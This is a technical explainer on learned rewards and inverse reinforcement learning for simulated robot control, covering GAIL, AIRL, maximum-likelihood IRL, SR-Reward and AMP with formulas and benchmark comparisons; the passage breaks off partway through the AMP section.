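# How reward estimation error affects agents trained on learned rewards in high-dimensional control

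## What is a learned reward, and how does an agent train on one?

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, an agent such as a robot's controller improves by trial and error, and a number called the reward measures its success. A programmer usually writes the function that computes this number. For many physical tasks nobody knows how to write it well, but a person or an existing controller can demonstrate good behaviour. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (Santana, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of feedback: in reinforcement learning a human expert scores the behaviour, and in imitation learning the expert demonstrates it. A learned reward combines the two approaches, because researchers estimate the reward function from data about expert behaviour and then train an agent on the estimate with ordinary reinforcement learning. The estimation step is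 called inverse reinforcement learning.

A learned reward is an estimate that is never exactly right, and training pushes the agent towards whatever scores highest under it. Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026) warn in *Principles of Robot Autonomy* that optimisation can exploit even a hand-written reward in ways its designer did not want. A learned reward can be exploited in the same way, and it also contains estimation errors.

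### A humanoid that must walk

In the current version of the Farama Foundation's *Humanoid*, a standard test task, the agent controls a simulated body with a torso, two arms and two legs. At each step, the simulator supplies a *state*, 348 numbers that describe the body's posture, its motion and the forces on it. The agent then chooses an *action*, 17 numbers that drive the joints. Older documentation lists 376 numbers for the state and describes the goal as walking forward as fast as possible without falling over.

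The *policy* is the rule that chooses an action in each state, usually a neural network. The *transition dynamics* are the environment's physics, which give the probability of every possible next state for each state and action. The environment's own reward, the *true reward*, depends mainly on speed and effort. The Farama Foundation's *MO-Humanoid* is a variant of the environment that reports these parts separately. A weight of 1.25 on forward velocity and 0.1 on the action's control cost recovers the standard reward.

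A policy's *return* is the sum of its rewards over an episode. Fu, Nachum and colleagues (2020), in *D4RL*, write the quantity that training maximises as

J(π) = E[ R(s₀, a₀) + γR(s₁, a₁) + γ²R(s₂, a₂) + … ]

where π is the policy, R the reward, and γ a *discount factor* between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. At γ = 0.99 a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% of an immediate one; at 0.97 it counts for about 5%. Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues (2021), in *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?*, trained more than 500,000 agents on learned rewards, and found that values between 0.97 and 0.99 worked well on all their tasks.

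One more quantity matters for everything about reward error. The *occupancy* of a policy is the distribution of states and actions that it visits, with later visits discounted:

d(s, a) = (1 − γ) × Σₜ γᵗ × P(sₜ = s, aₜ = a)

The return equals the average reward under this occupancy distribution, divided by 1 − γ. An error in the reward for a posture therefore affects a policy's measured return only in proportion to how often the policy adopts that posture. But the distribution changes with the policy, so a harmless error can become harmful during training. For example, if the learned reward for crawling is too high, the error is harmless while the humanoid walks but matters once training shifts the policy toward crawling.

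### Training with the true reward hidden

The process starts with expert data. Orsini and colleagues used 11 demonstrations per task, each a recorded trajectory of states and actions, and kept only every twentieth state–action pair. For HalfCheetah, a running task with episodes of 1,000 steps, that leaves about 550 pairs. A neural network then learns to map a state and an action to a number, which serves as the reward. In their study, this network was a discriminator, a classifier trained to distinguish expert data from agent data.

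Next, the policy acts in the simulator, which returns the next state. The training code replaces the environment's reward with the network's output, and a standard reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy to increase its return under this learned reward. Most methods then alternate between updating the reward and updating the policy under the new reward until both settle, as Gammelli and colleagues describe. In the discriminator version, the agent's latest behaviour provides new negative samples, which are examples of what the expert does not do.

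The reward can also be finished first and then frozen. *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (2025), a survey, notes that a policy can then train on it with practically any deep reinforcement learning method. Training a new agent from scratch on a frozen reward, called *relearning*, is more vulnerable to reward errors than alternation, because there are no further reward updates that may remove a flaw once the agent finds it.

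Starting from a good policy helps little when the reward is bad. Orsini and colleagues started training from a policy that already copied the expert, but it usually got worse quickly because the discriminator and the network that predicts future return both started with random weights. In most environments, the overall gain from starting this way was very small.

Researchers use the true reward only to score the policy. Ten times during each run, Orsini and colleagues ran the policy for 50 episodes and averaged its undiscounted return on the environment's reward. Their main reported result is the 95th percentile across many combinations of training settings, roughly what one could expect after trying 13 combinations at random and keeping the best. In this respect the evaluation is more favorable than real use, because choosing the best combination requires knowing the true return, and a roboticist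 with no true reward can't measure it.

The environment's reward doesn't always match what the expert was trying to do. In one task, a simulated hand opens a door, and the reward is highest when the door is fully open. The human demonstrators sometimes stopped slightly short of that, so a perfect imitation of them would earn less than the maximum reward. Orsini and colleagues still consider the environment's reward a reasonable measure.

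### Copying the actions instead

Behavioural cloning uses no reward. It treats the demonstrations as supervised learning data, with the state as input and the expert's action as the correct output, and trains the policy to reduce the difference between its action and the expert's. For the humanoid, this means predicting 17 action values from 348 state values. A large practical advantage is that the method needs no simulator or trial and error.

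When the policy runs, a small error can leave the torso leaning a little further than the expert's ever did. The data contain less information about that posture, so the next error is larger, and the policy drifts into states that no demonstration contains. Gammelli and colleagues call this mismatch between training data and visited states *covariate shift*. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) describes compounding errors as more benign where states and actions are discrete, and as a serious problem in continuous control. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that the error can grow exponentially with the length of the task, even when the physical system is stable. The same paper gives preliminary evidence that more complex policies may avoid this growth, and finds that expert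 data with good coverage avoids it. Another remedy, the DAgger algorithm, runs the learner, asks the expert what to do in the states it reached, and adds the answers to the data. It works well, but it requires an expert who can be consulted during training.

A reward function, by contrast, assigns a number to every state and action, including those the expert never visited. Gammelli and colleagues give the example of a robot that must cross a city quickly. A cloned policy learns to turn right at a particular intersection, which doesn't help it at an intersection missing from the expert's routes. A learned reward might capture a preference for roads with higher speed limits and fewer stop signs, which applies on any street. The reward may also remain useful when the agent's body or the physics changes. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut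 and colleagues, 2026) contrasts a cloned policy, tied to the dynamics it trained on, with a reward that can in principle transfer to new ones.

The reward network was trained on the same demonstrations as the clone, so its output for a stumbling posture that appears in none of them is an extrapolation. But unlike the clone, the agent stumbles during training and experiences what follows, so it can learn to recover, provided that the learned reward ranks recovering above lying on the floor.

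### Online and offline training

In *online* training, the agent acts in the environment, collects new data with its current policy, and uses that data to improve the policy. In *offline* training, it learns from a fixed dataset of transitions and doesn't act in the environment until training ends. Offline training is attractive for physical robots. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) point out in *Physical AI*, a survey of robot learning, that real attempts consume time, equipment and energy, often need a person to supervise or reset the robot, and can break things.

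Offline datasets vary widely in size. A typical dataset in Fu and colleagues' D4RL collection has a million steps. The Farama Foundation's *Human* dataset for the door task has 25 human demonstrations totaling 6,729 steps, or about 269 each.

The two regimes expose an agent to reward error differently. An online agent can reach any posture the physics allows, including ones for which the reward network had no data, but it observes what its actions do there. An offline agent has to guess what happens after an action that the dataset lacks. Fu and colleagues note that a standard algorithm running only on expert trajectories can produce diverging estimates of future return. A common response is to keep the policy close to the recorded behaviour. This also limits how far the policy can move into regions where the reward is badly estimated, but it limits how much the policy can improve.

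### The usual test tasks and their scores

Most experiments use simulated bodies from a small set of benchmarks. According to the documentation of EnvPool, a simulation library, HalfCheetah has 17 state numbers and 6 action numbers, and the one-legged Hopper has 11 and 3. Fu and colleagues describe Ant as a four-legged robot with 8 degrees of freedom. The Adroit tasks use a simulated five-fingered hand. There are 24 action numbers in the Farama Foundation's *Adroit Pen* and 28 in its *Adroit Door*, where an arm also moves the hand. The full system can have up to 30 actuated degrees of freedom, according to the foundation's *Adroit Hand*. The DeepMind Control Suite humanoid in MotrixLab's *3D Humanoid Robot* has 21 controlled joints.

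| Task | Action numbers | What the policy must do |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3 | hop forward on one leg |
| HalfCheetah | 6 | run forward |
| Ant | 8 | move on four legs |
| Humanoid | 17 | walk forward without falling |
| Control Suite humanoid | 21 | stand, walk or run |
| Adroit pen | 24 | turn a pen to a target orientation |
| Adroit door | 28 | undo a latch and open a door |

"High-dimensional" can therefore refer to the state or to the actions. The humanoid has a very long state vector and a moderate number of action dimensions, while the door task has only 39 state dimensions but 28 action dimensions. Motion-capture humanoids add another difficulty because their expert data, which are recordings of human movement fitted to a simulated body, contain postures but not the joint torques that would reproduce them.

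Success on the small tasks is weak evidence of success on the large ones. Orsini and colleagues got excellent results on HalfCheetah, Hopper, Walker2d (a two-legged walker) and Ant without any explicit safeguard against an overfitted discriminator, but such safeguards mattered more on Humanoid and the Adroit tasks.

Raw returns are hard to compare across tasks, so researchers rescale them. Fu and colleagues use

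score = 100 × (agent's return − random policy's return) / (expert's return − random policy's return)

and *How to Mitigate the Distribution Shift Problem in Robotics Control* (2026) still reports its results this way. Orsini and colleagues use the same scale from 0 to 1. Suppose that an agent earns 1,412 on the Adroit door task. *Double Check Your State Before Trusting It* (2022) lists reference returns of −56.51 for the random policy and 2,880.57 for the expert, so the agent scores 50. An extra 1,000 of return is worth 34 points on that task but fewer than 8 on the hammer task, where the references are −274.86 and 12,794.13.

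A score of 100 means the agent performs as well as a particular expert, which may not be the best possible policy. For Adroit, the expert in Fu and colleagues' benchmark is a policy trained by cloning human demonstrations and then fine-tuned with reinforcement learning. For the running tasks, it is an agent trained on the true reward. An agent can outperform either expert and score above 100.

### Reward error, regret and the rewards that fit equally well

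*Reward error* is the learned reward minus the true reward for a given state and action, with both on the same scale. *Regret* is the true return of the best policy minus the true return of the policy the agent ended up with. Villin and colleagues use a stricter version of regret for rewards that must work under several sets of physics. For each set, they find the optimal policy for the learned reward and measure how far its true value falls short of the best possible. They then take the largest shortfall.

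The size of a reward error does not determine how much regret it causes. A learned reward that is wrong by 1,000 for a posture the humanoid can never reach causes no regret, while a much smaller error elsewhere can change what the agent does.

This is one reason why behaviour alone does not determine a reward. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) gives the extreme case, a reward of zero everywhere, which is consistent with any expert because it makes every policy optimal. Doubling every reward also leaves the best policy unchanged. A less obvious case is *potential shaping*, which adds γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state) to the reward at each step, where Φ can be any function of the state. If Φ is the height of the humanoid's head, the humanoid gains reward when its head rises and loses reward when it sinks. Over an endless episode, the discounted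 sum of these additions is −Φ(s₀), because all the other terms cancel. This depends on the starting state but not on the policy. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) cites a 1999 proof that such shaping always preserves the set of optimal policies.

More demonstrations do not remove this ambiguity. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) shows that even perfect knowledge of the optimal policy leaves the reward undetermined, because the policy is not enough to determine how much of an action's value comes from immediate reward and how much from later rewards. This is often harmless, since a reward with the same optimal policies as the true one is enough if it is used only to compute an optimal policy (*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, 2024).

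Adding a constant to every step's reward makes no difference when all episodes have equal length, but it can change what an agent learns when lengths vary. The humanoid's episode ends when it falls, so a positive constant encourages it to stay up and a negative one encourages it to fall early. Orsini and colleagues saw this effect in tasks with variable episode lengths, where a reward formula that is always positive did much better than the alternatives. They suspect that the agents were learning largely from this bias rather than from the expert. The advantage disappeared once the researchers added an *absorbing state*, which lets the learned reward continue after an episode has ended.

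Changing the physics can also break the equivalence between two rewards. If the learned reward depends only on the current state and action, its shaping term contains an average over possible next states, which depends on the body's mass, the floor's friction and the rest of the dynamics. With a heavier torso, the shaping terms no longer cancel, and two rewards that produced the same walk may produce different ones. This dependence on the dynamics can also help identify the reward. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* shows that optimal policies under two sufficiently different sets of dynamics, or two discount rates, determine the reward up to a constant. Villin and colleagues build on such results to choose which dynamics the expert should demonstrate in. Their guarantees assume a finite number of states and a reward that is linear in known features. A humanoid whose state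 consists of 348 continuous numbers meets neither condition without further approximation.

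## How is a reward inferred from expert demonstrations?

Because many rewards fit the same behaviour, an inference method needs a rule for choosing one. For a body like the humanoid's, the method has to apply that rule using samples and a neural network. Adversarial methods compare the expert's behaviour with the agent's and reward whatever looks more like the expert's. Maximum-likelihood methods look for the reward that makes the recorded actions most probable. SR-Reward, a 2025 method, uses only the demonstrations to estimate which features the expert will encounter next.

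### GAIL: a classifier as the reward

Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), introduced in 2016, grew out of an older form of inverse reinforcement learning that searches for a reward under which the expert earns more than any other policy. This search was very slow because each candidate reward required its own run of reinforcement learning to find out what the best competing policy would earn.

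Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, proved for finite sets of states and actions that if the search puts no restriction on the reward, training on the reward it finds yields a policy with exactly the expert's occupancy, meaning that the agent visits each state–action pair as often as the expert does. In the proof, the reward for each pair is the Lagrange multiplier that enforces this constraint.

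Exact matching is impractical with real data because a few hundred recorded state-action pairs leave almost all others with an estimated expert occupancy of zero, and a policy that matched the data exactly could never visit them. GAIL therefore replaces the strict constraint with a smooth penalty. *Matching Multiple Experts* (2026) gives the resulting objective as the Jensen–Shannon divergence (a measure of how far apart two distributions are) between the policy's and the expert's occupancies, minus a bonus for the policy's entropy, or randomness.

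A discriminator makes this practical. For each state and action it outputs a number D between 0 and 1, its estimate of the probability that the pair came from the expert. Santana writes its loss on one labelled pair as

loss = −y ln D(s, a) − (1 − y) ln(1 − D(s, a))

where y is 1 for expert data and 0 for agent data. The original GAIL paper used the opposite labels, which also reverses D in every reward formula, but most modern code uses the labels above.

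Write ρE and ρπ for the occupancies of the expert and the agent. If training uses equal amounts of data from both, a given pair contributes −ρE ln D − ρπ ln(1 − D) to the average loss. The derivative of this with respect to D is zero when ρE/D = ρπ/(1 − D), so the best possible discriminator is

D = ρE / (ρE + ρπ)

Two formulas for turning D into a reward are common. GAIL uses −ln(1 − D), which equals ln(1 + ρE/ρπ) when D is optimal. The other is ln D − ln(1 − D), which equals ln(ρE/ρπ) under the same condition. *A Pragmatic Look at Deep Imitation Learning* (Arulkumaran and Lillrank, 2021) links the second formula to a different measure of distance between the occupancies, the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

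Suppose a certain stride accounts for 0.02 of the expert's occupancy and 0.01 of the agent's. Then D is 0.02/0.03, or 0.67, and the two rewards are 1.10 and 0.69. Both encourage the agent to use the stride more. The next table shows what happens as the agent's occupancy rises and the expert's stays at 0.02.

| Agent's occupancy | D | −ln(1 − D) | ln D − ln(1 − D) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.67 | 1.10 | 0.69 |
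| 0.02 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0 |
| 0.04 | 0.33 | 0.41 | −0.69 |

An adversarial reward measures how much less the agent currently uses a behaviour than the expert does. As the agent learns to use the expert's stride more often, the reward for that stride falls, although the task has not changed. The discriminator therefore needs constant retraining.

In each round, the training code updates the discriminator with several passes through a mix of the expert's pairs and the agent's latest ones, then trains the policy on the new rewards. These passes don't bring the discriminator to its optimum, so the reward only approximates the formulas above.

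If the procedure succeeds, D is 0.5 wherever the expert and agent go. The reward there is then constant, at 0.69 or 0 depending on the reward formula, and a new agent trained on it from scratch would learn nothing. Where neither goes, both occupancies are zero and the formula for D is undefined, so the network's output is an extrapolation. GAIL therefore trains a policy, but its final discriminator is a poor reward for training a new agent.

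### AIRL: keeping a reward after training

Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL) changes the discriminator so that something useful remains when training ends. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, gave it the form

D = exp(f) / (exp(f) + π(a|s))

where f is the output of a trainable network and π(a|s) is the probability that the current policy assigns to the action, which the training code can compute directly. With this form, ln D − ln(1 − D) becomes f − ln π(a|s). The agent's reward is f plus a bonus for actions that the policy rarely chooses, and the bonus keeps the policy from becoming too predictable.

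When training succeeds, D again ends at 0.5, but this now requires exp(f) = π(a|s), so f equals the logarithm of the expert's probability of choosing the action. That is also the action's *advantage*, the amount by which its long-term value exceeds the value of the state. So f still ranks actions, unlike GAIL's discriminator, which is flat.

However, f depends on the physics of the training environment, as shaped rewards do, so with a heavier torso it would still favour the old movements. AIRL addresses this by splitting f into two networks:

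f(s, a, s′) = g(s, a) + γh(s′) − h(s)

Here s′ is the next state. The terms with h have the same form as potential shaping, so h can absorb the part of f that comes from long-term value, leaving g as the reward to keep. Fu, Luo and Levine proved that g equals the true reward plus a constant if the dynamics are deterministic and meet a technical condition, and if both g and the true reward depend only on the state. They also proved that a learned reward can remain correct under all dynamics only if it depends on the state alone. The humanoid's true reward includes a cost for the action, so the first result does not apply to it.

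In the original AIRL experiments, AIRL imitated about as well as GAIL and did far better when the environment changed after the reward had been learned. But Zeng, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Maximum-Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees*, left AIRL out of their main comparison because it performed poorly even after a lot of tuning.

Arulkumaran and Lillrank compared seven methods on four simulated bodies, giving each method the same tuning budget. Behavioral cloning scored higher than both GAIL and AIRL on three of the four bodies. On Hopper, for example, it scored 1,006, compared with 13 for GAIL and 445 for AIRL. Arulkumaran and Lillrank recommend trying non-adversarial methods first.

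Errors in the learned reward may not fully explain those low scores. On Walker2D, the reinforcement learning algorithm that the adversarial methods used scored only 536 when it trained on the true reward, while the demonstrations averaged 1,107. Since the algorithm falls this far short even with the true reward, its scores with a learned reward are weak evidence of that reward's quality.

### Maximum likelihood: the reward that best explains the actions

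*On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes AIRL as an adversarial way of solving a maximum-likelihood problem. Maximum-likelihood inverse reinforcement learning tackles that problem without a discriminator. It assumes that the expert usually takes good actions but with some randomness, so that the probability of an action grows with its long-term value Q:

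π(a|s) = exp(Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(Q(s, b))

The sum runs over all available actions b, and becomes an integral when actions are continuous. Q is the immediate reward plus the discounted value V of the next state, and V(s) is the logarithm of the sum in the formula. This π is the policy that maximises return plus an entropy bonus. A learned reward with parameters θ therefore implies a policy π_θ, and the method searches for the θ under which that policy would most probably have produced the demonstrations:

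L(θ) = E_expert[ Σₜ γᵗ ln π_θ(aₜ|sₜ) ]

For example, suppose the humanoid can either step or lean when pushed, and the expert steps 80% of the time. If both choices start with a learned reward of 0, the implied policy steps 50% of the time. The expert steps more often than that, so the gradient raises the reward for stepping by an amount proportional to 0.8 − 0.5 and lowers the reward for leaning by the same amount. The changes stop when the policy also steps 80% of the time, which happens when the reward for stepping is higher than the reward for leaning by ln 4, or about 1.39.

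Only the difference between the rewards matters here, since adding 10 to both would leave the policy unchanged. Doubling them, however, would raise the probability of stepping to 94%, so the likelihood can identify the scale of the rewards, which behaviour data otherwise leaves ambiguous. This assumes that the expert's randomness reflects how close the alternatives are in value. If the expert always steps, the likelihood keeps rising as the rewards move apart, and no finite difference maximizes it. The limits of the network or an explicit penalty then determine the scale.

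Over a whole episode the same logic applies to trajectories. Zeng, Li and colleagues derived the gradient of the likelihood:

∇L(θ) = E_expert[ Σₜ γᵗ ∇r_θ(sₜ, aₜ) ] − E_agent[ Σₜ γᵗ ∇r_θ(sₜ, aₜ) ]

where the agent follows the policy that θ implies. Each update raises the learned reward along the expert's trajectories and lowers it along the agent's. The agent's trajectories thus act as negative samples, as they do in GAIL. The difference comes at convergence. When the two sets of trajectories match, the two terms cancel and the reward stops changing, but it doesn't become flat.

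Zeng, Hong and Garcia (2024), in *Structural Estimation of Markov Decision Processes in High-Dimensional State Space*, rewrite the likelihood as the expert's return under the learned reward minus V at the starting state, which is the highest return plus entropy bonus that any policy could achieve. A reward that is high for every posture therefore doesn't increase the likelihood, because it raises both terms. For the likelihood to be high, the reward has to make the expert's behaviour close to the best available.

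### Nested and single-loop training

The obvious way to maximise the likelihood is a *nested* procedure. An inner loop trains a policy to optimality under the current reward, an outer loop makes one small change to the reward, and the process repeats. Econometricians have long used a similar scheme to estimate people's preferences from their decisions. The nested procedure is practical when the states fit in a table. But for a humanoid, if each inner run took a million simulator steps, a thousand reward updates would take a billion steps.

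The *single-loop* algorithm of Zeng, Li and colleagues updates the reward without first training the policy to optimality. Each iteration estimates Q for the current policy and reward, improves the policy by one step, samples one trajectory from the expert's data and one from the agent, and moves the reward parameters along the difference between the two gradient terms.

The agent's trajectory now comes from a policy that is not yet optimal for the current reward, so the algorithm risks lowering the reward along paths that the optimal agent would no longer take. It controls this error by changing the reward more slowly than the policy. Under assumptions about how quickly the starting state's influence fades and how smoothly the reward depends on its parameters, Zeng and colleagues proved that reaching a tolerance ε takes a number of updates proportional to 1/ε², so halving the tolerance requires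 four times as many updates.

The proof guarantees only that the likelihood's gradient becomes small, so a reward represented by a neural network may not be the best one available. If the reward is linear in known features, any point where this happens is the global optimum. The experiments replace the exact policy step in the theory with a few updates of a standard deep reinforcement learning algorithm.

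Those experiments used one expert trajectory per task and averaged the results over six random seeds. On Humanoid, the average return was 78 for cloning, 3,016 for GAIL, and 5,390 for the maximum-likelihood method with a reward that depended only on the state. The expert's return was slightly lower, at 5,351. On Hopper, HalfCheetah, Walker and Ant, the better of the maximum-likelihood method's two versions reached between 84% and 88% of the expert's return. The comparison with GAIL is fairer than many because both methods used the same underlying reinforcement learning algorithm.

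A high imitation score doesn't show that the reward is accurate, since the policy and reward were learned together. In a harder test, Zeng and colleagues learned a reward on one version of Ant, then used it to train an agent in a second version with different dynamics. That agent earned a return of 188, which is 59% of the 320 earned by an agent trained on the true reward. An agent trained on AIRL's reward earned 130.

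The single-loop method needs a simulator because it samples new agent trajectories in every iteration. The 2024 journal version outlines an offline extension that first estimates the physics from recorded data, then penalises the reward where that estimate is uncertain.

### SR-Reward: learning from the demonstrations alone

*SR-Reward* (Azad, Padar and colleagues, 2025) learns a reward offline, without a simulator or a model of the physics. The reward doesn't depend on what the agent does. The policy can train at the same time as the reward, but the two networks aren't trained against each other.

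The method uses the *successor representation*, a record of where a policy is likely to go next. When the states and actions form a finite list, the record has one entry for each pair, containing the expected number of future visits to it, with later visits discounted. For a body with continuous posture, almost every exact state occurs only once, so Azad and colleagues count features instead. An encoder network converts the state into a list of non-negative numbers that sum to 1. Attaching the action to this list gives the feature vector φ(s, a). The successor vector M then satisfies a Bellman equation, which defines a long-term quantity by what happens now plus its own value one step later:

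M(s, a) = φ(s, a) + γ E[ M(s′, a′) ]

Here s′ and a′ are the expert's next state and next action. For a walking expert, one encoder feature might become large when the left foot is on the ground. Its entry in M would then estimate how much of that feature the expert will encounter from this point on. The learned reward is the length of the vector, the square root of the sum of its squared entries:

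r(s, a) = ‖M(s, a)‖₂

Training minimises the sum of several losses. The *Bellman loss* is the squared difference between the two sides of the Bellman equation for steps sampled from the demonstrations:

‖ M(s, a) − (φ(s, a) + γM(s′, a′)) ‖²

The *prediction loss* trains another network to predict the encoded next state from the encoded current state and the action, which pushes the encoder to keep information about movement. The *magnitude loss*, max(r − 1, 0)², penalises rewards above 1 because very large rewards make reinforcement learning unstable. The last term lowers the reward for slightly altered copies of the expert's data, which serve as negative samples.

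For the first 10,000 steps, training updates only the reward networks. After that, each step samples a batch of demonstration data, updates the reward, and passes the batch with its new rewards to an offline reinforcement learning algorithm. The only unusual requirement is that each sample include the expert's next action, which demonstrations already contain.

Azad and colleagues interpret the length of M as a count of how often the expert visited a state and action, citing earlier work in which this length tracked visit counts. The connection is looser than this suggests, because visit counts depend on how often the expert arrives at a posture, while the vector for that posture describes what the expert does after leaving it.

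The normalisation further weakens the link between a successor vector's length and how common the current state is. The encoder's outputs always sum to 1, so the state entries of an exact successor vector sum to 1/(1 − γ) over an endless episode, whether the state is common or rare. With γ = 0.9, the sum is 10. Suppose there are two features. If one has the value 1 at every future step, the state entries are (10, 0), with a length of 10. If both have the value 0.5 at every future step, the entries are (5, 5), with a length of about 7.1. Leaving the action entries aside, the exact length therefore measures how concentrated the expert's future features are.

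The losses can also conflict. At γ = 0.99 the state entries would sum to 100, so with the 128 encoder outputs used in the experiments, the exact vector's length would be at least about 8.8. The magnitude loss pushes that length towards 1 or below, so the trained network could not fully satisfy both losses. Azad and colleagues support using the length with experiments and leave the theoretical justification to future work.

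### SR-Reward against the true reward and cloning

The main experiment covers eight tasks from the D4RL collection and three simulated robot-arm tasks from ManiSkill2: picking up a cube, stacking one cube on another, and turning a faucet. Azad and colleagues trained two offline algorithms, f-DVL and sparseQL, with either the true reward or SR-Reward, and compared them with behavioural cloning. Each score below averages five random seeds, and a D4RL score of 100 equals the reference expert's return. The ManiSkill2 datasets contain no rewards, so those rows have no true-reward result.

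| Task | Cloning | f-DVL, true reward | f-DVL, SR-Reward | sparseQL, true reward | sparseQL, SR-Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 86.3 | 84.4 | 82.8 | 86.6 | 82.3 |
| Hopper | 108.7 | 110.7 | 108.3 | 110.3 | 109.6 |
| HalfCheetah | 104.9 | 104.7 | 103.8 | 106.2 | 106.0 |
| Walker2d | 71.4 | 84.4 | 78.5 | 84.0 | 74.5 |
| Adroit door | 76.9 | 97.0 | 98.4 | 78.3 | 104.1 |
| Adroit hammer | 114.3 | 90.5 | 111.5 | 71.3 | 117.2 |
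| Adroit pen | 105.0 | 109.7 | 97.8 | 108.8 | 105.0 |
| Adroit relocate | 93.2 | 92.4 | 88.2 | 80.7 | 90.9 |
| PickCube | 91.8 | – | 88.8 | – | 96.7 |
| StackCube | 51.4 | – | 70.7 | – | 71.0 |
| TurnFaucet | 20.3 | – | 35.4 | – | 51.6 |

The true reward gives the higher score in 11 of the 16 comparisons, including all eight on the running and walking tasks. Most of those gaps are small. The largest with sparseQL is on Walker2d, where the learned reward scores 74.5 and the true reward 84.0, but the standard deviations across seeds are 7.9 and 13.8, so five seeds are too few to show that the gap is real. The 46-point difference on the hammer task, 117.2 against 71.3, is much larger than the noise.

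The final score on the hand tasks is the return under the manually designed reward, so apart from the effect of discounting, an ideal learning algorithm couldn't improve its score by training on a different reward. The hammer result therefore shows that sparseQL had trouble learning from the true reward on this dataset and that SR-Reward was easier to learn from, but not that SR-Reward was more accurate. Azad and colleagues instead take the results on the hand tasks as evidence of how hard it is to design a good reward manually.

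The cloning results support this reading. On the hammer task, cloning uses no reward and scores 114.3, well above both algorithms trained on the true reward. Averaged over the eight D4RL tasks, sparseQL scores 98.7 with SR-Reward's learned reward and 90.8 with the true reward, while cloning scores 95.1. The learned reward's lead is therefore smaller over cloning than over the true reward, and most of its lead over cloning comes from the door task, where sparseQL with SR-Reward scores 27 points higher. On the other seven tasks, the two are within about four points of each other.

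Cloning does well here partly because there is plenty of expert data, which also helps offline algorithms. SparseQL learns only from actions in the dataset, so when nearly all of them are good, even an uninformative reward might produce a good policy. The main comparison doesn't include the same algorithms trained with a constant reward, which would measure how much SR-Reward contributes.

Azad and colleagues trained agents on 10, 50, 100 or 500 demonstrations. Every method performed worse with fewer demonstrations, and the learned reward was about as robust to smaller datasets as the true one. On the running and walking tasks, they also tried datasets that mixed expert and mediocre behaviour. SR-Reward cannot distinguish the two, whereas the true reward can, yet agents trained on either reward scored about the same. SR-Reward may tolerate imperfect demonstrations, as Azad and colleagues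 conclude, or these tasks may not be very sensitive to the choice of reward.

The case for learning a reward is stronger on ManiSkill2, where SparseQL with SR-Reward beats cloning by about 20 points on StackCube and 31 on TurnFaucet, the tasks that require the most precision. Scores reflect speed as well as success, and 100 means finishing in about 150 steps. The StackCube result varies a lot between seeds (standard deviation 18.4), but the TurnFaucet gap is much clearer. Without a true-reward baseline, these results can't show how much errors in the learned reward reduce performance on these tasks.

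The reported results also depend on how Azad and colleagues chose which policy to test. Every 10,000 training steps, they measured the policy's true return over 25 episodes, and for each seed they kept the best policy, out of about 100 on the D4RL tasks. They then tested that policy on 50 new episodes. This removes the effect of a lucky evaluation, but the results still benefit from selection by true return. If an agent improved for half its training and then began to exploit an error in the reward, the reported result would come from before the decline.

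Two door policies trained with f-DVL, one on the true reward and one on SR-Reward, proposed similar actions for the same observations across all action dimensions. But those observations came from 50 trajectories in the offline dataset, where both policies had training data, not from states that either policy reaches after its own mistakes.

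## How is a reward inferred from state transitions alone?

GAIL, AIRL and SR-Reward all need the expert's actions, but motion-capture recordings and ordinary videos don't contain them. *Noise-Conditioned Energy-Based Annealed Rewards (NEAR)* (Diwan, Urain and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a dancer, who can't realistically convey the muscle activations behind a routine. An operator can steer a robot remotely and record the commands, but this takes a lot of effort and often limits how complex the motions can be.

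Without the expert's actions, the demonstrations consist of state transitions, pairs (s, s′) of successive states. Behavioural cloning can't use these directly because it has no actions to copy. An agent can still learn from them through a learned reward, which is high whenever the agent's transition resembles the expert's. The agent finds the actions that produce such transitions by trial and error.

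### When a transition determines the action

Yang, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *Imitation Learning from Observations by Minimizing Inverse Dynamics Disagreement*, worked out when this is as good as knowing the actions. They assume that the expert and the agent have the same body and the same physics. Writing KL for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, ρ for occupancy, π for the agent and E for the expert, they proved that

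KL[ρπ(s, a) ‖ ρE(s, a)] = KL[ρπ(s, s′) ‖ ρE(s, s′)] + KL[ρπ(a|s, s′) ‖ ρE(a|s, s′)]

The left side is the mismatch in states and actions. The first term on the right is the mismatch in transitions, which the agent can reduce without seeing any expert actions. The second is the *inverse dynamics disagreement*, the mismatch between the actions the agent and the expert use to produce the same transition.

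If only one action can produce each transition, the second term is zero, and matching the transitions also matches the actions. A leg swinging through the air with one motor per joint comes close to this case, because each change in the joints' motion requires specific torques.

The assumption of a shared body fails for most motion-capture data. A human actor and a simulated humanoid have different masses and joints, so the humanoid may be physically unable to reproduce some recorded transitions exactly.

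### AMP: a discriminator on pairs of states

*AMP* (Peng, Ma and colleagues, 2021) introduced adversarial motion priors and showed that demonstrations containing only state transitions can produce convincing movement. The method was designed for computer animation, where a character should complete a task and also move naturally. Its total reward is a weighted sum of a hand-written task reward and a learned style reward, each with a weight of 0.5 in the task experiments, so the learned part replaces only some of the true reward.

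The style reward comes from a discriminator that takes two successive states as input. The code first reduces these states to features of the movement: the pelvis's velocity, the joints' rotations and velocities, and the positions of the hands and feet. None of these features describes the task, so the same kind of style reward can accompany many tasks.

GAIL's discriminator outputs a probability, and its training signal can vanish when the output gets close to 0 or 1. AMP instead trains the discriminator by least squares to output 1 for a transition x from the dataset and −1 for one from the agent:

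loss = E_data[(D(x) − 1)²] + E_agent[(D(x) + 1)²] + (w/2) E_data[‖∇D(x)‖²]

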